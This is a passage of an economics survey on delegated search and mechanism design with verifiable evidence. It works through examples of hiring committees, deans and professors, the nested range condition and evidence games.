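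These guarantees depend on each option having only two possible outcomes. Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel show that when x and y can vary separately, the principal may get almost nothing. In their example, each of n options costs slightly less than 1 to investigate. Each has a 1/n chance of being worth n to the principal and, independently, a tiny chance of being worth a huge amount to the agent. On average, an option is worth 1 to each of them, slightly more than it costs to investigate.

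If she accepts only options that are good for her, the agent expects about 1/n from each investigation and doesn't search. To make him search, she has to accept options that are worthless to her but valuable to him. He then keeps investigating even after finding an option worth n to her, because it is worth nothing to him, and she bears the cost of every further step. The share of the benchmark she can get falls in proportion to 1/n. In Armstrong and Vickers' model, the principal accepts some bad projects to keep the agent searching. Here, the need to keep him searching can cancel almost all the benefit of delegating.

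The outcome also depends on who pays for the search. If the principal pays for all of it, the agent has no reason to limit his investigations, and again she cannot secure any fixed share of the benchmark. But she can secure half of the benchmark if each of his investigations costs her half of what her own would, as a specialist contractor's might.

She can also secure a fixed share by deciding in advance how to split the cost of each investigation. For example, the owner might pay most of the cost of interviewing promising candidates and leave the recruiter to pay for the others. She sometimes does better than she would by searching alone, because an agent who shares her preferences could do all the work at his own expense.

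### Options that arrive one at a time

Despite the link with the gambler, the guarantee doesn't hold when the agent himself sees the options one by one and must propose or discard each on the spot. Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022) show this in *Delegated Online Search* with an example that has two rounds and the following possible options.

| Round | Probability | Value to the principal (x) | Value to the agent (y) |
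|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 25% | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 16 |

If the principal did the search herself, she would take the option worth 8 when it appeared and otherwise wait for 4, which gives her 5 on average. Suppose instead that she delegates and will accept the option worth 16 to the agent. By waiting, he expects at least 16/4 = 4, more than the 3 he could get in round 1. He therefore always waits, even when the option worth 8 to her has appeared, and she gets at most 4.

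Her best deterministic rule rejects the option he wants most. If she accepts only the option worth 8 in round 1 and the one worth 2 to him in round 2, waiting is worth 1.5 to him and he proposes the option worth 8 when he finds it. She gets 4.25 on average, even though she rejects a good option a quarter of the time in round 2. She must see y to use this rule. If she saw only x, she could not tell the two round 2 options apart and would get at most 4.

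With n rounds, this temptation to wait can cut her payoff to the order of 1/n of what she would get by searching alone. She can always get at least 1/n by accepting options only in the round with the best average. If the agent can see k rounds ahead, or can propose up to k options, her share is on the order of k/n. The worst cases occur only when the agent's best and worst options differ enormously in value to him, and she can secure more when his values of y are closer together.

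### Choosing several options

An owner may need to fill several posts at once. The recruiter then proposes a set of candidates, and each party's payoff is the sum of its values for the candidates in the set. The guarantee now depends on which sets are possible.

The simplest family of constraints, called matroids, includes "at most three people" and "at most one person per department". In a matroid, any part of a permitted set is also permitted, and whenever one permitted set is larger than another, some option in the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the rules. The best guarantee for matroids was a quarter of the benchmark until *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, November 2026) raised it to one half, the best possible.

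Their rule divides the options into groups and gives each group its own threshold and number of places. One of their examples, recast here as recruiting, shows why thresholds alone are not enough. The owner has two posts to fill. Two candidates are each certain to be worth 1 to her and 2 to the recruiter. A third is worth 1 to the recruiter, and is worth 12 to the owner with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. With full information she would get 4.75 on average.

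If she accepts any two people, the recruiter always proposes the steady pair and she gets 2. If she reserves one post for the third candidate and accepts that person only when the value is 12, she gets 13 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, or 4 on average. Keeping the second steady candidate out of the reserved post leaves it empty three times out of four but doubles her average payoff.

Other constraints are harder. Under a fixed budget, for example, any part of an affordable set is affordable, but one expensive option may rule out several cheap ones. Under general constraints of this kind, a gambler cannot guarantee any fixed share of what the prophet gets. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, Banihashem and colleagues proved in 2025 that a delegating principal can guarantee such a share. She does better than the gambler because the agent sees all the options before he chooses, and he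 never leaves out an acceptable option that he could add.

The 2025 guarantee was about 11% of the benchmark. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised it to 29/70, about 41%, in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*. They prove that one rule in a fixed family achieves this share, but give no limit on how long it might take to find that rule. A simpler rule, which accepts any set whose total x reaches a single threshold, guarantees 30%. They also found cases where no rule can guarantee more than about 48%, even if it uses chance and takes the agent's preferences into account.

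### Several agents

A principal might also ask several agents for proposals and choose the best one. In the two-project example, suppose a different agent holds each project. Neither agent has anything else to propose, so both propose their projects and nothing is hidden. The principal takes the project with the higher x and gets the full 2/3.

Usually each agent has several options. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, study a principal who accepts whichever proposal has the highest x. If the agents can see one another's options, the agent with the best option must propose an x at least as high as the second-best agent could offer, or risk losing. The principal's loss is therefore at most the average gap between these two agents' best options, and she can use this rule without knowing the distribution of x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and each agent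 has ten options, she loses at most about 0.1.

This works only if the agents are similar. If one of them holds all the valuable options, the others put no pressure on him, and even a principal who knows the distribution can secure only half of the benchmark. Competition can also fail if the agents do not know what the others have found. When they differ, or their interests are not independent of the principal's, there can be an equilibrium in which they all propose the options worst for her.

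Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, attribute most of the benefit of adding agents to the larger pool of options. They also consider agents who try to give the principal as little as possible while keeping some chance of winning. With k agents who have identical sets of possible options, a simple threshold rule still gives the principal a share of the benchmark that approaches 1 as k grows, with a shortfall at most of the order of (ln k)/k.

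### When the principal doesn't know n, or cannot check x

The principal's best threshold depends on the number of projects, which she cannot observe. With n projects whose values are independent and uniform, a flat threshold t gives her an expected value of (1 − tⁿ)(1 + t)/2. If she believes that the agent has twenty projects, her best threshold is about 0.83, and she expects 0.89 out of a possible 0.95. If he has only two, this threshold gives her 0.29, which is worse than accepting anything he proposes. She loses less from the opposite mistake, since the threshold that is best for two projects gives her 0.67 if he has twenty.

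She does not always need to know the exact number of options. If each option on a fixed list turns up independently with a known probability, the proof of the median rule still works, because a missing option counts as one with x = 0. The proof requires independence, so it does not carry over directly if options tend to turn up together, for instance because a lazy recruiter finds few candidates and a diligent one finds many.

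The principal also needs to know how the values are distributed, since otherwise she cannot tell whether a given x is high. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that without this knowledge no rule for a single agent can secure a fixed share of the benchmark. A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can estimate the distribution as she goes. Hajiaghayi and Shin cite work from 2024 on how to do this, both with agents who care only about the current round and with agents who plan ahead.

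The guarantee disappears if the principal cannot check x, because an agent facing a threshold of 1/3 will claim that his favourite project is worth at least that much. In the two-project example, the principal then gets the payoffs in the table's first row, as if she had set no threshold. If she must pay to check, the agent can still misstate x when he thinks a check is unlikely, as in the model of costly inspection by Hajiaghayi and colleagues.

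Limited exaggeration does no harm if the principal knows the limit. Suppose the agent can overstate x by up to 0.1. He will overstate it by as much as he needs to, so a project passes a threshold of 0.433 on the claimed value exactly when its true x is at least 0.333. The principal makes the same choices as before and gets 0.593. If she doesn't know how far he can exaggerate, any threshold she sets on the claims will be too strict for some agents and too lenient for others.

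## A hiring committee that can hide certificates but cannot forge them

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the principal learns the true value of any option she adopts. The technology firm from the opening section has less information, because its hiring committee can withhold a candidate's coding certificates, though not forge them. Goel and Hann-Caruthers treat the firm's owner as the principal and the committee as the agent.

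The owner knows how many candidates there are, so the committee cannot conceal that a candidate exists. The owner must also hire exactly one of them, and so cannot threaten to leave the post empty.

### The reports open to the committee

The committee's type consists of every candidate's x and y. For each candidate, the committee can report any x no higher than the true value. If two candidates have x values of 0.8 and 0.3, the committee can report 0.5 and 0.3, or 0 and 0, but not 0.8 and 0.4. It can report any values of y, because no document proves whom the committee likes.

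A mechanism is truthful if none of these reports gets the committee a hire it likes better than the one it gets by reporting honestly. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that in every truthful mechanism, the owner draws up a shortlist of at least one person based only on the reported x values, and the committee gets its favorite person on it. Raising a reported x may add names to the shortlist but cannot remove any.

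Such a mechanism is truthful. The committee can only understate x, which can only shorten the list, and it gains nothing from misreporting y, because the owner uses y to pick the committee's favorite from the list.

For the converse, take any truthful mechanism and let L(x) be the set of candidates whom a committee with true values x could get hired by some report open to it. This set has the three required properties:

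- It is never empty, because the committee can always report honestly and somebody then gets the job.
- It does not depend on y, because the same reports are open to the committee whatever its tastes.
- It can only grow when x rises, because a committee with better certificates can still make every report it could make before.

When the committee reports honestly, the mechanism must also hire its favorite candidate in L(x). Otherwise, the committee could make a different report that gets its favorite hired, and the mechanism would not be truthful.

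Without evidence, the shortlist cannot respond to the committee's reports, so it becomes the fixed menu of the opening section. Certificates let the owner lengthen the menu when the committee proves that a candidate is good, but they never let her shorten it. If she struck a weak candidate off the list when a strong one turned up, a committee that preferred the weak candidate would withhold the strong one's certificates.

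Because someone must be hired, the list has to include at least one candidate even when the committee shows no certificates. Showing more certificates never removes a name, so this default candidate is on every list.

### The cutoff for two candidates

With two candidates, a default and a challenger, the owner only has to decide when to list the challenger alongside the default. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that she does best with a cutoff on the challenger's x alone, even though a truthful mechanism could base this decision on both x values in complicated ways.

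For any truthful mechanism, let c be the highest value of x at which the challenger would be off the list if both candidates had that value. Compare the mechanism with the rule that lists the challenger when the challenger's x is at least c.

- If both candidates are below c, or both are above it, the two mechanisms produce the same list, because a list can only grow as x rises.
- If only the default reaches c, the simple rule hires the default, who is the better of the two.
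- If only the challenger reaches c, the simple rule lets the committee choose. This gives the better candidate a chance, which the original mechanism may not have done.

The simple rule is therefore at least as good for the owner whatever the candidates' values.

To find the best cutoff, suppose x and y are independent. Listing the challenger changes the hire only if the committee prefers the challenger. The owner learns nothing about the default's x from that preference, so she expects the default's x to be average. She should list the challenger when the challenger's x is above average.

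In the two-project example the cutoff is therefore 1/2. Half of the time the challenger misses it, and the owner gets the default, worth 1/2 on average. Otherwise the committee is equally likely to pick the default, worth 1/2, or the challenger, now worth 3/4 on average. Her expected payoff is

½ × ½ + ½ × (½ × ½ + ½ × ¾) = 9/16 ≈ 0.563

This closes three eighths of the gap between 1/2 and the full-information benchmark of 2/3. An owner who only wanted to maximize her chance of hiring the better candidate would put the cutoff at the median of x instead of the mean. Here the median and mean are equal, and she hires the better candidate 5/8 of the time, compared with half the time if the committee could claim anything.

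To apply this rule, the owner can name a default and a cutoff, and let the committee hire either the default or anyone whose certificates reach the cutoff. The committee then has to show certificates only for the person it chooses. The owner must be able to stick to the rule even if she sees a challenger just below the cutoff who is clearly better than the default.

For more than two candidates, Goel and Hann-Caruthers conjecture that cutoffs are still best. When all values are uniform and independent, they show that the best cutoff rule uses the same cutoff for everyone but the default. With ten candidates, their formula gives a cutoff of about 0.70 and a payoff of about 0.74, compared with 0.91 under full information. The committee hires the default about a third of the time. As the number of candidates N grows, the payoff approaches 1, but slowly, because the best cutoff is about 1/√N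 below 1.

### What the power to hire nobody is worth

The payoff of 0.563 is lower than the 0.593 from a flat threshold in the two-project example with free verification. The principal in that example could reject a proposal and take neither project, so the difference does not show that evidence the agent can hide is worth less.

Suppose the owner could also leave the post empty. She could demand certificates proving that x is at least 1/3 and hire nobody if the committee showed none. The committee cannot forge certificates, so it cannot get a weaker candidate hired, and it has no reason to hide certificates that qualify its favorite. The hires are therefore the same as under the flat threshold, and the owner gets 0.593 from the same certificates.

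Goel and Hann-Caruthers observe that their results would also hold if the committee could claim anything, provided the owner caught the committee whenever it overstated a candidate and then took the default.

### When the committee's tastes are related to the owner's

Goel and Hann-Caruthers find that the ally principle from the opening section holds here when x and y follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, the best cutoff c solves

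c·Φ(tc) + t·φ(tc) = 0, where t = ρ/√(2 − ρ²)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is its density. The cutoff falls as ρ rises. Solving the equation for a few values shows how much discretion the committee should get.

| Correlation between x and y | Best cutoff | Share of challengers the owner rules out |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
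| 0.5 | −0.33 | 37% |
| 0.9 | −1.31 | 9% |

A committee that shares the owner's preferences should have a free choice, and one with opposite preferences should have none. In the two-project example with y = 1 − x, the committee picks the challenger only when it is worse than the default. The owner therefore never lists the challenger and gets 1/2, as she would without certificates. Certificates help an owner against a hostile committee only if she can also refuse to hire. With that power, she could secure 0.552 in this example, as the previous section's table showed.

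### A lie that the principal needs

So far the owner has lost nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, showed that the nested range condition determines when this can be done without loss. The condition requires that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C directly. The committee satisfies it, because hiding some certificates and then some more is the same as hiding them all at once.

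Green and Laffont's own example, which Strausz sets out, shows what happens otherwise. It has three types and two outcomes. We can picture the agent as a job applicant at grade 1, 2 or 3, and the outcomes as a junior and a senior post. Grade 1 can pass for grade 2, and grade 2 can pass for grade 3, but grade 1 cannot pass for grade 3. Grade 3 can only present itself as grade 3. All three prefer the senior post, with these payoffs:

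| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior post | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Senior post | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The employer wants to give grade 1 the junior post and the other two grades the senior post. She can do this by reserving the senior post for applicants who present themselves as grade 3. Grade 3 applicants do so honestly, and grade 2 applicants by exaggerating. Grade 1 applicants cannot present themselves as grade 3, so they get the junior post.

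No truthful mechanism in which applicants only report a grade achieves this. It would have to give the senior post to anyone who reports grade 2, because honest grade 2 applicants should get it. Grade 1 applicants would then report grade 2 and get it too. The employer's plan works only because she expects some applicants to exaggerate and sets her standard accordingly.

The previous section ended with a similar case, in which an agent could overstate x by up to 0.1. If the principal had set her threshold for claims at 0.333, the true value she wanted, projects worth only 0.233 would have got through. Exaggeration within a limit breaks the nested range condition because two small exaggerations can add up to one that exceeds the limit. For example, a week of coaching may let an applicant pass for someone slightly better, but not for someone far better.

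Evidence of timing can satisfy the condition. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, mention people who can claim to have arrived later than they did, by waiting outside, but not earlier. This example satisfies the condition because waiting twice has the same effect as waiting once for longer.

Limits on how much evidence an agent can present also cause trouble. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, explain this with a related condition called normality, which requires that every type can present one body of evidence that proves everything it could prove. Suppose that some applicants hold a certificate in databases, some in security, and some in both, but the interviewer has time to read only one document. An applicant with both certificates cannot distinguish himself from people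 who have only the one he shows, so normality fails. The nested range condition fails too, because it implies normality.

### Naming the evidence along with the outcome

Strausz's repair changes what the mechanism specifies. In Green and Laffont's model, the report serves as the evidence, so an applicant who presents himself as grade 3 both makes a claim and backs it up. Strausz separates the two. The applicant makes a claim that nobody checks, and the mechanism responds with an outcome and the evidence he must show to get it. Strausz compares this to a person with $10 in his pocket, who can say that he has $20 but cannot show it.

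In the example, the employer promises a junior post to anyone who claims grade 1 and presents himself as grade 1. She promises a senior post to anyone who claims grade 2 or grade 3 and presents himself as grade 3. A grade 2 applicant can now truthfully claim grade 2 and get the senior post, because he can present himself as grade 3, which a grade 1 applicant cannot do. The employer makes the hires she wanted, and everyone reports his grade truthfully.

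The general argument repairs the step that failed in the opening section. For any mechanism, let e(t) be the evidence that type t shows and o(t) the outcome he gets. The new mechanism asks the agent for his type and gives him o(t) if he reports t and shows e(t). An agent of type t who claims to be type t′ must therefore show e(t′). If he doesn't have that evidence, the lie fails. If he does, he could have obtained o(t′) in the original mechanism, where he preferred o(t). Honest reporting is therefore his best choice, and the revelation principle holds again.

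Jesse Bull and Joel Watson (2007) and Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov (2008) had already let the agent add an unverifiable claim to his evidence. In their most general mechanisms, the agent states his type, the principal asks for particular evidence, and the agent then decides what to present.

#### Asking for a document at random

When the agent has time to show only one document, it can help for the principal to choose at random which one to request. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a case in which the principal wants to pay $1 to agents who hold two documents and nothing to those who hold just one. If an agent claims to have both, she tosses a coin to choose which one to ask for, and fines him $10 if he can't produce it. An agent with both documents always collects the dollar, while an agent with one would lose $4.50 on average by claiming to have both, so he has no reason to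 lie.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show what this method can achieve when the principal can require evidence by contract, pick the required item at random and impose a large enough penalty for failing to show it. An agent can then pass for another type only if he holds every item that type holds. The principal can achieve exactly those assignments of outcomes in which each type likes its own outcome at least as much as that of any type it can mimic. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that such large fines would be unnatural in many settings. A hiring committee that lost a genuine certificate would also be fined.

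#### When the agent may stay silent

Strausz's repair assumes that the agent must show the evidence specified in the mechanism. In practice, he may be free to show something else, or nothing. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz examine when this freedom leaves the principal worse off.

Suppose an employee specializes in either databases or security and wants to keep working in his own field, while the firm wants to move him to the other one. He can prove his specialty or show nothing. With a binding contract, the firm can let him choose between a database job that requires proof of security expertise and a security job that requires proof of database expertise. He can qualify only for the job he likes less, and he has to take it. If he is free to show nothing, the firm must assign some job to an employee who does so, and a specialist in that job's field will show nothing to get it.

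The difficulty disappears if some outcome, such as dismissal or a large fine, is the worst one for every type, because the firm can impose it on a committee that stays silent. It also disappears if the nested range condition holds, so the owner in Goel and Hann-Caruthers' model loses nothing by being unable to force the committee to disclose its certificates.

All of these results take the agent's evidence as given. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies agents who must search for evidence, or whose actions produce only a random signal related to their type.

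### Finding the best mechanism

A suitable mechanism can exist and still be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues study a principal who must sort agents into classes, such as loan applicants into risk categories, and who knows which types can pass for which others. They show that if the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This is true even when there are only two outcomes and every type prefers the same one.

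The principal's problem can be hard even with only two outcomes. She has to decide which reports to accept, and accepting a report admits every type that can make it. In the earlier example, accepting grade 3 admits grades 2 and 3. With hundreds of types and overlapping abilities to mislead, every report may admit some people she wants and some she doesn't, so she has to compare combinations of reports.

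Strausz's repair does not make this search easier, because the principal still has to work out which evidence to request from each type. Random requests backed by large penalties would make it easier, because one type could then mimic another only if it held all of the other's evidence, and this relation satisfies the nested range condition.

When the revelation principle holds and all types rank the outcomes in the same way, Zhang and colleagues find the best deterministic mechanism by treating the task as a network problem. Each type gets a chain with one link for every outcome, and a link's capacity is the principal's loss from giving that outcome to that type. Cutting one link in each chain assigns an outcome to each type. Further links, with capacities too large to be worth cutting, connect the chains of types that can pass for one another and rule out every assignment that would reward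 a lie. The cut that splits the network in two with the smallest total capacity gives the best truthful mechanism, and computers can find it efficiently.

The method does not cover the hiring committee, whose ranking of candidates is part of its private information. When types have different preferences, finding the best deterministic truthful mechanism is NP-hard in general, even with three outcomes. Allowing lotteries makes the problem tractable again, because the principal can then solve it by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints.

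Lotteries can also give the principal results she could not otherwise get. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two types can each pass for the other, and both value three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3. The principal needs to give type A the middle outcome and type B either of the others. A deterministic truthful mechanism has to give both types the same outcome, so it fails for one of them. But she can give type B an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, which is worth 2 on average, so neither type gains by posing as the other.

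### Evidence in place of payments

The owner uses evidence because she cannot vary the committee's pay with its choice. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) start from rules that a principal could make truthful by charging for outcomes, and look for the smallest set of lies she must be able to detect or prevent when she can't charge.

An earlier result by Dimitris Fotakis, Piotr Krysta and Carmine Ventre concerns a government that allocates business licences for different cities. A company can exaggerate how much a licence is worth to it, but the government can check whether the winner has enough goods in stock to justify the bid. If each company wants only one particular set of cities, this check can replace payments. Payments can make a rule truthful only if raising a bid never makes a company lose its licence. Under such a rule, underbidding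 cannot help, and the stock check prevents overbidding.

The result fails if companies are interested in more than one set of cities. Suppose a company values a licence for city A at 10 and one for city B at 8. The government gives it A only if it values A at least 5 more than B, a rule the government could enforce by charging 5 more for A. Without charges, an honest company gets B although it prefers A. It can get A by understating its value for B as 4. The stock check does not detect this lie because the company has not overbid on anything.

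Ceppi and colleagues show that, with two possible outcomes, the lies to guard against are those that exaggerate how much the agent prefers his favorite to the other. He can do this by overstating the value of his favorite or understating the value of the other. A check that catches only overstatement therefore works for companies that want only one of the outcomes, but fails for those that can understate the value of the other.

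## A professor who can keep quiet about bad news

The hiring committee had evidence about other people and had favorites among them. An agent may instead have evidence about himself and want the principal to think as well of him as possible. Commitment mattered a great deal to the competition authority, but Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) show in *Evidence Games* that, under natural conditions, a principal facing such an agent gains nothing from it.

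### Asking for a raise

A professor asks his dean for a raise. The dean, who is the principal, wants to pay him what he is worth to her, since he may leave if she pays less and she wastes money if she pays more. Her loss is the square of the gap between his salary and his value. The professor wants as much as he can get. He may hold evidence that he can hide but not forge, such as a journal's letter accepting or rejecting his latest paper.

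Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter hold good news and are worth 90, and a quarter hold bad news and are worth 30. Suppose the dean sets the salary after seeing what the professor shows her. A professor with good news shows it, which no one else can do, and gets 90. A professor with bad news would get 30 if he showed it, so he keeps quiet. Professors without evidence are also silent, and they outnumber those hiding bad news by two to one. The silent professors are therefore worth (2 × 60 + 30)/3 = 50 on average, and the dean pays each of them 50.

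A professor who hides a rejection therefore gains 20. Each professor with no evidence to show loses 10, because the dean cannot tell him from those hiding a rejection. The dean's average loss is 150. If nobody could show evidence, she would pay everyone 60 and lose 450, so evidence removes two thirds of her loss even though professors can hide it.

### Why silence unravels, and where it stops

Suppose instead that the professors worth 60 also have a document proving their value, and the dean knows that everyone holds evidence. If they all stayed silent, she would pay the overall average of 60. Those worth 90 would do better to show their evidence. The rest are then worth 50 on average, so those worth 60 show theirs too. Only those worth 30 remain, and the dean pays them 30 whether they speak or not. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom described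 it around 1980.

Unravelling requires the dean to be sure that a silent professor is hiding something. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985 with a model in which some agents have perfect evidence and others have none. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the condition for where disclosure stops. The salary for silence, s, must equal the average value of all silent professors, both those without evidence and those whose evidence shows a value below s.

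If values are uniform between 0 and 100 and half of all professors hold evidence, s is about 41. If 90% hold evidence, s is about 24, and if 99% do, it is about 9. So even when only one professor in a hundred lacks evidence, about 9% of those who have it gain by appearing to have none.

### Why a promise does not help

Now suppose the dean announces binding salaries before the professor decides what to show. She would like to pay professors with bad news less than those with none, but a professor will reveal a rejection only if he earns at least as much as he would by staying silent. She can therefore identify professors with rejections only by paying them at least as much as the professors she values more.

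She could pay 55 for bad news and 45 for silence. Every professor would then reveal what he had, but her average loss would rise from 150 to about 269, because she would be paying more for bad news when it should lower the salary. Moving the two salaries closer together reduces the loss until both are 50, which is what she paid without commitment.

The general proof is similar. In equilibrium, an agent hides evidence only to be mistaken for someone more valuable to the principal. To separate the two, a committed principal would have to give the less valuable agent a larger reward. She cannot help valuable agents who lack proof, because anyone could imitate them by staying silent.

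Hart and colleagues assume that every agent wants a higher reward, whatever he knows. They also assume that, for any belief the principal holds about him, one reward is best for her, and her payoff falls steadily as the reward moves away from it in either direction. The agent must be able to show all the evidence he has, and the nested range condition from the previous section must hold. Finally, the equilibrium must be what they call truth-leaning.

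The last condition rules out implausible equilibria. Suppose a fifth of professors have only an acceptance letter and are worth 102, and a twentieth have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, both groups show the acceptance and get their average worth, 90. In another, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean would suspect anyone who showed an acceptance of hiding a rejection.

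A truth-leaning agent tells the whole truth when he gains nothing by hiding part of it, and there is always a tiny chance that he reveals everything by accident. If professors normally don't show acceptances, anyone who does show one probably has no other evidence, so the dean should pay him 102. Professors would then start to show their acceptances, and the equilibrium in which they stay silent would break down.

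Jiang (2020) shows in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the principal has only finitely many actions. A dean who has to choose from a few salary grades could be in this position.

#### The right to silence

Hart and colleagues apply their result to criminal trials. In the United States, the judge and jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Since 1994, English law has warned suspects that their defence may suffer if they fail to mention something they later rely on in court. The theorem implies that a court gains nothing by binding itself to ignore silence, and Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from it.

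The conclusion holds for a court that wants only to match each punishment to the crime. The model leaves out other reasons for the right to silence, such as protecting suspects from pressure during questioning. It also assumes that the court knows how often innocent people have no evidence to show. A jury that underestimated this would punish them too harshly.

### When a promise does help

The theorem fails if agents want different things. Hart and colleagues change the example so that there are only two kinds of professor, who are equally common. One is worth 60 and has no evidence, and the other is worth 30 and has bad news. The first still wants the highest salary possible, but the second wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties he dislikes.

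Without commitment, the dean pays 30 to anyone who shows bad news and between 45 and 60 to anyone who stays silent. The professor with bad news prefers any salary in that range to 30, so he hides the news. Everyone gets 45, and the dean's average loss is 225. With commitment, she can promise 30 for bad news and 75 for silence. The professor with bad news now reveals his rejection, because 30 is closer than 75 to the 50 he wants. Her average loss falls by half, to 112.5, and salaries of 35 and 65 would reduce it to 25.

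Once a professor has been silent, she knows he is worth 60 and would rather pay him that than what she promised. But she has to keep her promise, because if professors expected 60 for silence, the one with bad news would hide it again.

The competition authority's strict rule worked because firms that lost their favorite merger had a second choice that suited the authority better. The professors in the original example all rank salaries the same way, so the dean has no second choice to steer them towards.

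Commitment can also help if the principal would rather give some agents either a high or a low reward than one in between. If the nested range condition fails, a truth-leaning equilibrium that is worse for the principal may exist alongside the best one.

### One post and several departments

Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the result to several agents. In their main example, a dean has one new post to give to a department. Each department wants the post and knows more than the dean does about the person it would hire, and some can prove how good that person would be.

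They show that the best mechanism gives the same result as an equilibrium in which the dean promises nothing, estimates each department's value and gives the post to the department with the highest estimate. Like the professor, each department tries to raise the dean's estimate of its value, so its best strategy does not depend on the other departments. The result is therefore the same if departments speak in turn and hear each other's claims, and lotteries would not help the dean.

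Their theorem also relaxes the requirement that all agents want the same thing. For example, some employees may want an assignment and try to look capable, while others may want to avoid it and try to look incapable. Agents may differ in the direction in which they push the decision, but they must agree on which decisions are equally good. The professor who wants a salary near 50 violates this condition. The departments' private information must also be independent, and each department must be able to present all its evidence at once.

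In the two-project example, suppose a different department holds each project, and each has a 50% chance of being able to prove its project's x. As in the salary calculation, a department shows its proof only if x is above about 0.414, and the dean values a silent department's project at 0.414. She can name one department as the favorite and give it the post unless the other proves a value above 0.414. If the other does, the post goes to the department with the higher proven value.

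The dean's average payoff is 0.569, compared with 1/2 without evidence and 2/3 if both departments always had proof. She would get 0.604 if departments never hid evidence, so most of her shortfall from 2/3 comes from missing evidence rather than concealment. Similar rules with a favorite arise when nobody has evidence but the dean can pay to check.

### Checking only one of two claims

So far each agent could present all his evidence, but in practice the principal may have time to look at only part of it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe a worker who tells an employer how he performed in two earlier jobs. The worker wants to be hired however he performed, and the employer has time to interview only one of his previous bosses.

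Suppose each performance was good or bad with equal probability, and the employer wants only workers who were good in both jobs. She could ask each worker which jobs went well, check one at random and hire him if his claim holds up. She would then hire everyone who was good in both jobs, but also half of those who were good in only one, because they would claim to have been good in both. Half of all workers were good in only one job, so she would make a mistake a quarter of the time, as often as if she hired nobody.

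No rule can do better, because any check that lets her hire a worker who is good in both jobs also lets in one who is good only in the job she checks. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the chances of a mistake with the worker who is good in both jobs and with each of the two kinds who are good in only one always add up to at least one. They call this the L-principle because the three kinds form an L on a grid.

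The worker's claims are more useful when performance varies by degree. Suppose his scores on two jobs are each uniform between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire him if they add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, her best rule is to check the first job and hire him if that score is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

She can do better by letting him choose which job she checks and hiring him if that score is at least 2/3. This rule makes two kinds of mistake:

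- It turns away workers with both scores below 2/3 but a total of at least 1, who make up 1/18 of the total.
- It admits workers with one score above 2/3 and the other too low, who make up 1/9.

The error rate is 1/6, and the L-principle shows that no other rule, even a randomized one, can reduce it. The threshold has to be above 1/2 because the worker always offers his better reference. At 1/2, she would accept every deserving worker, but a quarter of all workers would be undeserving and accepted anyway.

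Random checks help in other cases. Suppose there are three earlier jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants workers who did well in at least two. She can ask a worker to name two good jobs and check one at random. Workers with at least two good jobs always get in. Those with only one have to name a bad job as well, so they are caught half the time. The error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule that does not use chance.

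With two claims, the employer does not need commitment either. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the number of possible types is finite, she can follow an optimal rule as a best response to what workers say. In the case with good and bad jobs, all workers with at least one good job claim to have two. If the employer checks the first job and finds that it went well, the second is equally likely to be good or bad. She is then indifferent between hiring and rejecting, so she has no reason to abandon the rule. But other equilibria may be worse for her, and Hart and colleagues point out that nothing in this setting singles out the best one.

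### How people treat silence

These results depend on the dean inferring that a silent professor is worth 50, and on the professor expecting her to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of inference in a laboratory. One participant held private information and could disclose it to another, who then had to act on the disclosure or the silence.

Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, whereas unravelling predicts that they disclose almost everything. Those who withheld more tended to expect receivers to be more trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Unravelling failed because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback, and senders took advantage of this.

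If the dean is only partly sceptical of silence, many professors can still hide bad news. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 100, every professor has evidence, and the dean sets the salary for silence halfway between the average value of all professors, which is 50, and the true average value of the silent ones. In equilibrium the salary for silence is about 33, and a third of professors hide their evidence. Their average value is about 17, so she pays them twice what they are worth on average.

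Commitment can help a principal who draws the wrong conclusion from silence, even where the theorem applies. In the original example, a dean who assumed that silent professors had no evidence would pay them 60, and her average loss would be 225. If someone else worked out that the right salary was 50 and she committed to paying it, her average loss would be 150.

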